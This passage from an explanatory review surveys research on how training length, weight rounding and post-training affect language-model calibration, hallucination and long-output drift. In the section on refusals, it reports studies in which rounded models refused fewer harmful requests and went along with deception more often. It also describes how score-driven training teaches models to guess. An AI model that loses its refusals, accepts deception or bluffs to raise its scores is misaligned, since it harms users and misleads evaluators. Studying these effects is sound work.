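With the fitted exponents, each extra bit moves the turning point to about 5.4 times as many tokens. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore moves it roughly 850-fold, far beyond any realistic training run. For models with well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect noticeable harm at about 5 bits and serious harm below that. They warn that their constants won't carry over to other models. According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), later researchers found that the law fits floating-point formats poorly. (These space their levels unevenly, unlike the integer formats in the example above.)

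Kumar and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a linear learning-rate schedule instead of a cosine one, and the trend remained. But both schedules lower the rate throughout the run, so the check couldn't separate the effect of more tokens from that of a longer decay.

### Tokens or the schedule, again

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) that the learning-rate schedule is the main cause. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints from six released model families. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, then hardly changed over some 10 trillion tokens (more than 3,000 per parameter) at a constant learning rate. The damage increased steeply once the rate began to fall, as Rofin and colleagues found for sharpness. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks after 3-bit rounding followed a similar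 pattern.

The paper's own training runs are better evidence because the data stayed the same throughout. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and made finished versions by lowering the rate at different points, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. These versions were trained on 75 to 625 tokens per parameter, but rounding their weights to 4 bits damaged them about equally.

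They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, the damage grew with the number of tokens, as in the original experiment. With a constant learning rate followed by a decay, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The schedule therefore explains much of the original trend, but perhaps not all of it. The smaller model, where the damage still grew, had more tokens per parameter at any given budget.

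In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) proposes that another cause is training that continues after the model has stopped improving. He rounded all 154 public checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 4 bits with the simplest method. The unrounded model reached its best perplexity at step 77,000, when the learning rate was still half its peak. Rounding raised perplexity by 13 per cent at that step and by 517 per cent at the last step, 143,000, though the unrounded model's perplexity had barely changed between the two. Rounding to 8 bits never raised perplexity by as much as 1 per cent.

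Those figures should be discounted somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues left out Pythia's checkpoints after step 98,000 because the model had probably begun to see its training data a second time. At step 100,000 the increase was 47 per cent, so most of the final increase came after the data had probably begun to repeat. The crude rounding also contributed, since the law fitted to GPTQ, a more careful method, gives an increase of only about 15 per cent for the finished model.

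One of Armstrong's experiments counts against a simple version of the learning-rate explanation, in which a high rate alone protects a model from rounding damage. He continued training from step 70,000 and repeatedly raised the rate back to its peak. After 30,000 more steps, rounding raised perplexity by 16.7 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent under the original schedule.

Changing the sharpness directly seems to work better. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. For each update, they moved the weights a short way in the direction that raised the loss, then used the slope at that point to improve the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It reduced the damage from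 4-bit rounding by 40 per cent compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. A developer can therefore limit the damage without cutting pre-training short. The method roughly doubles the computation for each step, but this run used it for only about 1 per cent of the tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a remedy that takes less compute, averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase. After 3-bit rounding, the averaged model had a lower loss than any version with learning-rate decay. They also found that mid-training made SmolLM3 much more sensitive to rounding, and that the instruction and preference training that followed made it less sensitive. A model's sensitivity to rounding right after pre-training is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the finished chatbot will be.

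### Training with rounded weights

A developer can also round the weights during training, which lets the model adapt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, did this in 268 runs, mostly with models of 74 to 595 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens. They compared each 4-bit model with one trained in 16 bits. With only the weights in 4 bits, training on ten times as many tokens widened the gap in loss by 43 per cent. With the activations (the values the model computes along the way) in 4 bits too, the gap was larger but grew by only 22 per cent. The gap grows much faster when the rounding comes after training. Under the law from Pythia, the same increase in tokens more than triples it.

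Kumar and colleagues treat low precision during training as a loss of effective parameters, as does *1-Bit Wonder* (2026). On this view, a model trained in 4 bits is more heavily over-trained than its parameter count suggests. Kumar and colleagues put the best training precision at 7 or 8 bits, and higher for small models trained on a lot of text.

More training may never close the gap. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) derives a bound on the loss from imperfect training. One part of the bound shrinks with more training steps, but another part, due to rounding error in the weights, does not necessarily shrink. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models whose weights could take only three values. These models kept pace with 16-bit models early in training but fell behind later, and the 120-million-parameter model fell behind sooner than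 the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

### Refusals, instructions and confidence

The evidence so far concerns loss or accuracy, but behaviour can change considerably while these hold steady. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, measures of text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in Llama 3.2 1B after GPTQ rounding, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lost only 21 points. The laws above suggest more damage in the smaller model, but they can't predict its refusals. For every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

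The rounding method mattered more than the number of bits. By one measure, GPTQ and AWQ, both at 4 bits, changed refusal rates by up to 51 and 57 points respectively. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed them by less than 3 points.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. If both were trained on the family's full 36 trillion tokens, they had about 9,000 and 21,000 training tokens per parameter, respectively. The results are percentages of replies.

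| Model and behaviour | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, simpler rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: follows explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| 4B: satisfies ordinary users' requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| 4B: goes along with deception | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| 4B: complies with harmful requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| 1.7B: complies with harmful requests | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
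| 1.7B: repeats itself heavily | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 42.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model still followed explicit instructions after rounding, but it did worse on the vaguer requests of real users and became more likely to deceive. Each test had only 300 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The smaller model often fell into loops under the simpler 4-bit rounding. This may explain some of its apparent compliance with harmful requests, if the judge model counted looping replies as compliance because they weren't refusals. The same rounding lowered this model's scores on four multiple-choice tests by at most about 5 points, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the looping.

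Confidence held up better in a study by Ayadi and colleagues, which examined how well a model's uncertainty about each token separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Among models that take up the same amount of memory, 4-bit ones generally offered the best balance of accuracy and reliability, while 2-bit ones did badly. This was true of the heavily trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and of OPT, whose larger models saw very few tokens per parameter. This is evidence against a drastic effect of training length on confidence at 4 bits, but the comparison doesn't measure how much rounding harmed any one model.

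None of these behavioural studies compares shorter- and longer-trained versions of the same model. The loss results suggest that 4-bit rounding probably harms a small, heavily trained model more than a large, lightly trained one, but they don't show whether the harm would be to refusals, instruction-following or something else. Qwen3's failures don't show whether heavier training was the cause, because the more heavily trained of the two models was also the smaller. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that smaller models are more sensitive to rounding, and that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive than dense ones of similar size.

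Anyone who relies on a rounded model can at least test the rounded copy itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that withholds answers when the model is too uncertain. Rounding three models to 4 bits lowered their accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points, but the system still kept errors below its 10 per cent limit because its developers had set the confidence threshold using the rounded models rather than the originals.

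## Calibration and invented facts

Withholding a system's least certain answers works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Theory predicts the effect of training length more clearly for calibration than for other parts of reliability. A model should be able to train on any amount of fresh text without becoming overconfident, but many passes over the same text can make it overconfident.

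### Calibration error on ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90 per cent confidence and five with 50 per cent.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

On average, the model's confidence is 20 percentage points away from its accuracy. Here both groups err towards overconfidence.

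A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users judge which answers to trust. The model in the table got five of the ten answers right, so it could bring its calibration error to zero by giving every answer 50 per cent confidence. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 for one that gives every answer the same confidence.

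### Why next-token training produces calibration

Nobody trains a base model (one fresh from pre-training) to report how sure it is. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why it should end up calibrated anyway. Take a model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 70 per cent on a set of questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss on whether the favourite is right is

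−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60 per cent on all those questions, the loss would fall to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts. Pre-training rewards any change that lowers the loss, so it should already have made such an easy one.

The argument has three parts, which are not equally well supported. First, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no re-mapping of its confidence would lower its loss. Second, they assume, based on a proof of a weaker claim, that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. Third, the re-mapping has to be easy for a model that generates one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, which it can do only if it can estimate, before it starts generating, how likely it is to end up answering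 "Paris".

This last condition makes the theory testable. A model can usually predict its answer to a trivia question, but not the answer it will reach after a page of algebra. Base models should therefore be calibrated when they answer immediately, but may not be when they reason in writing first.

To test this, the researchers gave two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions to 28 base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and to post-trained models. They sampled 50 answers to each question from each model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the model's confidence.

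Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When the base models reasoned through the mathematics in writing, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the models gave it in too few of their 50 attempts. An answer given 30 times, for example, had a confidence of 60 per cent but was right close to 100 per cent of the time.

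In a further experiment, the researchers tested the mechanism by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models. The add-on was trained to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. When the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned in writing, and also when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

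### Fresh text

As long as each batch of pre-training text is new, training keeps correcting the model's confidence on unseen text, so the number of tokens per parameter shouldn't affect calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues didn't sort their models by training length, but they included models as different as Llama 3.1 70B, with about 200 training tokens per parameter, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 60,000. They found no significant difference in calibration between base models that answered directly. Heavy over-training evidently doesn't ruin calibration, though a comparison across model families trained on different data could miss a small effect.

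The best evidence on under-trained models is older. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on about 0.4 to 210 tokens per parameter. On ordinary text, the calibration error dropped very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. They concluded that an under-fitted model can be well calibrated. The exception was at fewer than about 1.5 tokens per parameter, when the model got almost none of the facts right, whatever its confidence.

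Pythia's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely rose above chance, but its calibration error kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. That seems unlikely, because the standard Pythia models trained for slightly less than one full pass through their data. Only the versions trained on deduplicated text began a second pass. A single checkpoint on a test the model could barely do is also weak evidence.

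They also found that Meta's larger OPT models were better calibrated. The larger models had fewer tokens per parameter, so this is evidence against a low ratio doing much harm. It doesn't show that a low ratio helps, because the larger models also used more computation.

More recent checkpoints look similar. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B on trivia and Jeopardy questions. They too measured confidence by the share of a model's probability that went to answers with the same meaning. The average calibration error over late checkpoints, which were trained on about 70 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, was between 0.02 and 0.07. Averaging would hide a slow drift in calibration, but a collapse would still be visible.

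Wang and colleagues give evidence that much of a calibrated model's apparent ability to judge what it knows is an ability to recognise hard questions. They took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and attached it, unchanged, to the answers of later checkpoints. On the trivia questions, this borrowed confidence separated the later checkpoints' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the later checkpoints' own confidence.

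To remove this effect, they kept only questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Borrowed confidence is the same for both checkpoints on these questions, so it does no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The checkpoints' own confidence had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.82 on trivia. So their own confidence does follow what the model has learned, but less closely than the results on all questions suggest.

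### Many passes over the same text

Training rewards a model for being highly confident about passages it has memorised through repetition, and that confidence is correct, but the same confidence can be badly misplaced on new text.

Developers of image classifiers often watch accuracy and keep training while the loss on new pictures rises, and some of these classifiers are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the better calibration of language models to their developers' habit of watching the held-out loss (the loss on text kept out of training) and stopping before it rises. Developers may find stopping in time harder as high-quality text runs short.

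Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, show how early held-out loss can start to rise. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs, or passes, over 75 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, at epoch 16 and rose from then on, ending well above its level after the first epoch. At epoch 16 the model had seen only 8 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. By that count it was still under-trained, but further training on the same text made it worse. It had too little distinct text, only half a token per parameter.

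Larger models reach the turning point after fewer epochs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that the best number of epochs on a fixed body of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) put the turning point at 9 to 14 epochs for one small model, whether the text had 10 million or 100 million tokens, and also found that it came earlier for larger models.

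Chai and Xiong fitted a formula for the loss added by repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text:

added loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The loss is in bits per byte of text.

For the model that Chen and colleagues trained, z at epoch 16 is 15 × 150/75 = 30, and the formula gives an added loss of nearly 0.8. An 8-billion-parameter model that makes four passes over 4 trillion tokens is heavily over-trained, with 2,000 tokens per parameter, but its z is only 0.006 and the added loss is less than 0.0001. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 361 million parameters, but it suggests that a few passes over a very large corpus will not noticeably harm a small model. The danger comes from training a large model on too little text, the same combination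 that Kaplan and colleagues found most prone to overfitting.

The rise in loss does not by itself show that a model has become overconfident, because loss can also rise when a model gets worse at its task. In a made-up example where overconfidence is the cause, a model gets six of ten questions right at 70 per cent confidence, and after more training it gets seven right at 99 per cent confidence. Its accuracy has improved, but its average loss has doubled from 0.70 to 1.39, and its calibration error has grown from 0.10 to 0.29.

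*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a possible example of this pattern in an ordinary next-token model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After the model's held-out loss began to rise, its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving, and the gap between its loss on the right option and its loss on the others kept widening. Overconfidence would explain why the held-out loss and the scores rose together, but they were measured on different text, so the paper's figures don't establish that overconfidence was the cause.

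Chen and colleagues measured loss and accuracy but not calibration, and nobody seems to have tracked calibration through a long pre-training run on repeated text. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on image classification and multiple-choice questions. They found that the later stages of training or fine-tuning improved accuracy slightly but made calibration much worse.

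A model can become overconfident without getting worse at its task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on worked reasoning for many epochs. The model became more confident in predictions that departed from the held-out examples, which is overfitting by the usual standard. Yet repeating a small set of examples gave better results than a single pass over a larger one, and the share of answers that the model finished properly rose from 24 per cent after one epoch to 89 per cent after 32. A developer who judged the model by its scores would keep the extra epochs and might not notice the change in its confidence.

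Some methods can delay or reduce the rise in loss. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, so that the model never trained on quite the same passage twice. The lowest loss fell to 3.841 and came at epoch 28. Yang and colleagues averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, which reduced the late rise because the models' individual errors partly cancelled out. If the theory is right, both methods should protect calibration too.

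### What post-training does to confidence

The chatbots people use have gone through post-training, much of which rewards something other than accurate probabilities.

Suppose a model is choosing between answer A, which is right 60 per cent of the time on questions of a certain kind, and answer B, which is right the other 40 per cent. Under next-token training, the best policy is to give A a probability of 0.6. Under reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer, a model that picks A with probability p earns on average

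0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The model that earns the most points always answers A, so a user who measured its confidence by repeated sampling would find 100 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer, affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. They checked the official reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

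Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one further trained by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pre-training and preference training does not.

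In experiments on LLaMA 7B, Zhu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on examples, raised calibration error, and raised it more when another model had written the examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback left the error about the same. This is nearly the reverse of the Mistral result, but Zhu and colleagues measured calibration using the probability of a single token, while Nakkiran and colleagues used the meaning of whole answers.

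Most other results also show that post-training worsens calibration, whichever step causes this. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) reports a higher calibration error in every post-trained model than in its base model, at every size. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same in every language tested, even languages that the instruction data probably didn't contain.

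Imitating good answers can make a model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) attributes this to the difference between the instruction data and the questions people later ask. Training adjusts the model's confidence on a narrow set of examples and does not correct it elsewhere. The paper's remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less than full probability to the example's next token and spread the rest over the other tokens. This reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

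The conversation format adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies models' overconfidence in their own answers as a basic cause of miscalibration after instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that a tuned model is more confident in an answer when it is presented as the model's own than when it is presented as the user's.

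The amount of fine-tuning also affects calibration. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning runs lasted ten epochs, and a measure of how well confidence picks out bad answers could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. A developer who uses accuracy alone to choose when to stop could easily stop at an epoch where calibration is poor.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that models' confidence correlated with their performance on science questions (about 0.8) but not on common-sense ones (about −0.1), and that the make-up of the pre-training data had effects that instruction tuning couldn't easily undo. These are effects of what the text contained rather than how much of it there was. Springer and colleagues found that over-training makes other abilities easier to damage, so calibration might also suffer more in post-training. Testing this would require comparing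 checkpoints after identical tuning, which none of this work does.

Users also don't see the probabilities that most of these studies measure. They see a fluent sentence, perhaps with "I'm fairly sure" in it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's stated confidence can be poor when its probabilities are good, or the reverse. (In long passages, even base models drift, with the mismatch between their uncertainty and their actual loss growing as the text goes on, according to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025).)

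### Training on a known set of facts

A calibrated model can still invent facts. If a user asks a base model for a birthday it has not learned, the model might spread its probability evenly over the calendar and then generate one date, such as 14 March. The probability it gave that date, about 1 in 365, is well calibrated, but the user sees only a confident-looking date. To invent less, a model has to learn more facts or decline to answer.

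To study what it takes for a model to know more facts, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models from scratch on nothing but facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. Their paper, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, used this data because it shows exactly which facts a model has seen. With ordinary training text nobody can tell, so a wrong answer could mean that the fact was missing, that the model failed to learn it, or that the text was wrong. Each fact in the Knowledge Graph has three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. The researchers gave the model the first two parts and counted its answer as a hallucination, or invented fact, if the completed fact was not in the training data.

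The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The full dataset contained more than 550 million facts, and most of the detailed results come from samples of 1 per cent (6.5 million facts) and 10 per cent. Each fact appeared once per epoch, so the number of epochs was the number of times a model was trained on it. Training on the smallest sample ran for up to 200 epochs.

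For a given set of facts, larger models and longer training generally led to fewer invented facts. Language models are normally trained for one or two epochs, but a model needed at least 20 to come close to the lowest rate of invention possible for its size. With model size and epochs held fixed, training on more facts raised the rate, because there was more to memorise and learning one fact helped little in learning another.

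Even the largest model with the longest training got about 5 per cent of the facts wrong on the smallest sample, after seeing each one up to 200 times. Always choosing the most likely answer, instead of sampling, cut this to about 1.5 per cent, partly because the model said less. Many questions had several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the model produced fewer of them this way.

No model got its error rate below 50 per cent on facts outside the training data, which is unsurprising because nobody can work out a song's name from its album's name. More troubling, the error rate on unseen facts eventually rose with more epochs, just as held-out loss does on repeated text. The 20 or more exposures that fix a fact in memory can therefore reduce the model's ability to generalise.

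Hron and colleagues estimate that reducing the rate of invented facts to 5 per cent takes a model about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size for its training tokens, and so about ten times the computation. The exact factor depends on the number of epochs. The smallest sample has roughly 80 million tokens, so the largest model was trained on about 10 tokens per parameter over 200 epochs, half the usual optimum, and only about 1 over 20 epochs. In both cases, the models with the lowest rates of invented facts were under-trained by the ordinary definition.

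Under-trained models may still invent facts. The models just described had ample capacity for a small number of facts and were trained on each one many times, while a large model trained briefly on the web has the capacity but not the repetition. If a fact appears once in every 100 billion tokens, then of the three models compared in the first section, the one with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens would be trained on it 3 times, and the one with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens would be trained on it 120 times. The larger model is likely to miss the fact because 3 repetitions are so few. The smaller model gets enough repetitions but has to store the fact alongside what it learns from forty times as much text, with a thirty-fifth of the parameters, so it may invent an answer too. Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge favours larger models suggests that capacity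 is the tighter limit for today's small models.

The figure of 20 exposures shouldn't be applied to real text. A well-known fact appears in a web corpus in many different wordings and alongside related facts, which probably makes it easier to learn than an isolated entry in a database. The models were also small, and the experiment covers only failures to recall something stated word for word in the training data, not errors from misreading a document or reasoning to a false conclusion.

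### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to spot the invented answers. They built some by adding a small classifier on top of the original model and others by retraining the whole model, which worked better. The detectors' accuracy rose with the size of the model they were checking, but this is weak evidence of better detection, because accuracy also rises when there are fewer wrong answers to find. If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a detector that never flags an answer is 95 per cent accurate.

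The researchers therefore measured precision (the share of alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of inventions caught), and combined them into one score across all alarm thresholds. This score fell as models got larger and made fewer errors, so the researchers concluded that the inventions of larger, longer-trained models are harder to detect.

The score depends on how common errors are, though they treat it as independent. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of invented answers, wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct ones, and checks 1,000 answers from each of two models.

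| Inventions in 1,000 answers | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The detector distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well in both rows. Its precision falls only because there are fewer inventions to find. This must explain some of the decline that Hron and colleagues report, but their results don't show how much of it has another cause. They acknowledge that the imbalance strongly affected the detectors and that they made no other correction for it.

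A model that is rarely wrong still creates a practical problem for users, because most warnings about its errors are false alarms and people stop checking them. But this doesn't mean that a better model's invented facts are more convincing.

### Hallucination rates of released models

The hallucination rates that companies and testers publish for finished chatbots can't be used to infer the effects of training length. One example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. The others in that group are mostly questions the model declined to answer, so the rate depends on how often the model declines instead of guessing.

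Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75 per cent. The second gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, so its rate is 20/70, or 29 per cent. The second model gives half as many correct answers but has a far lower hallucination rate because it declines more readily.

Models learn to decline questions largely in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, citing earlier work, that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores teaches the model to guess. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, it gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining.

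Released models also differ in size, data and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, and companies keep the sizes of the leading closed models secret. Two models from the same company can have very different hallucination rates after identical pre-training if only one was later trained to answer "I don't know".

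## Long outputs that wander, repeat or turn incoherent

An error in a long output can lead to more errors, unlike a wrong answer to a single factual question, because the model predicts each token from text that includes what it has already written. One odd sentence can make the whole next page worse. Average loss doesn't capture this effect because it measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote.

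### How small errors build up

During pre-training, a model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, and its predictions get worse as that output becomes less like the training text.

Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error from which the model never recovers. The chance of avoiding such an error is 90 per cent over 100 tokens, 37 per cent over 1,000 and under 1 per cent over 5,000. Real models often recover from errors, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it explains why a model that can write a nearly perfect paragraph may still produce a useless ten-page document.

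*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures the build-up by comparing a model's log loss, which is its ordinary loss on human text, with its entropy:

entropy = average of −log(probability the model gave each token it wrote)

Entropy is how uncertain the model is while it writes. If the model wrote as people do, the two would be equal. When entropy is higher than log loss, the output is too random and tends towards incoherence, and when it is lower, the output tends to repeat itself. (This is a different property from the calibration of single answers.)

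In excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the output at an entropy of about 0.5 was a numbered list of tropical storms. At about 2.5 it was readable encyclopaedia prose, and at about 5 it drifted from flavoured syrups to lemons, magazines and Nashville.

Earlier theory gives a limit on how fast the gap can grow. If a model's loss is ε above the unavoidable minimum, its entropy at token t can differ from its log loss by as much as

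ε + √(εt)

In the worst case, with ε = 0.01, that is 0.11 at the first token, 1.0 at the hundredth and 3.2 at the thousandth.

The researchers measured the gap in 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, log loss stayed level or fell slightly on the human versions, while entropy kept rising on the models' own versions.

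### Whether larger models drift less

For prose, larger models drift hardly any less than smaller ones, even though they predict better. The researchers fitted the gap as a power of the parameter count, so an exponent of zero means size makes no difference and a more negative exponent means the gap shrinks faster as models grow.

| Text | Exponent predicted by theory | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
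|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold increase in scale narrows the gap by only a fifth. Narrowing it tenfold takes ten billion times the scale, and the same multiple of training text if text and parameters grow together. At an exponent of −0.33, it takes about a thousand times the scale.

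The predictions come from a deliberately simple model of derailment. A generator learns words by counting them, and goes off the rails whenever it produces a word that it saw only once in training. The chance of this falls with the number of training tokens, m, as

m^(1/α − 1)

where α describes how quickly words become rarer as one goes down a frequency list. In the code, α was 1.5, so the chance falls as the cube root of m. In the prose it was close to 1, so the chance barely falls at all, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar.

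The match with the measurements is encouraging but loose. The formula assumes an endless vocabulary, an assumption that does not hold when α is below 1, and α was slightly below 1 for Wikipedia. Three kinds of text are also too few to establish the relationship.

The theory is also about the amount of data, while the measurements compare model sizes. Only Pythia has published training details, so in the other three families the effect of size couldn't be separated from that of the amount or kind of training text. The researchers suspect that the newer families improve faster because of mid-training on better and less varied text.

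All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. The smallest model tested therefore had about 730 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25, yet the gap for prose was about the same. There is no sign that the ratio matters much for drift within this range, although a benefit from size could be masking harm from fewer tokens per parameter.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

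Chatbots do write long, coherent answers, partly because developers reduce the chance of picking unlikely tokens. Some methods remove the least likely tokens at each step. Developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 changes these to about 65, 28 and 7 per cent. The model is then less likely to pick the third token and start to wander. But human writers sometimes pick that token, and in those cases the model's loss is 2.66 instead of 2.30.

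The experiments showed the same trade-off. Lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the temperature that closed the gap between them was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning also generally reduced entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest Qwen2.5 models with too little entropy. Lower entropy makes outputs less varied, which matters to anyone who samples many attempts at a hard problem or uses a model to write training data.

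The trade-off may be avoidable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* proves that one could close the gap without raising log loss, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each candidate token. The procedure requires far too much computation to use, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

### What more pre-training does to repetition

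In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training length by comparing checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models, which keeps a model's size fixed while the amount of training text varies. They asked for lists of 25 items where far fewer exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, and always took the model's most likely token. They classified each item as correct, invented or repeated.

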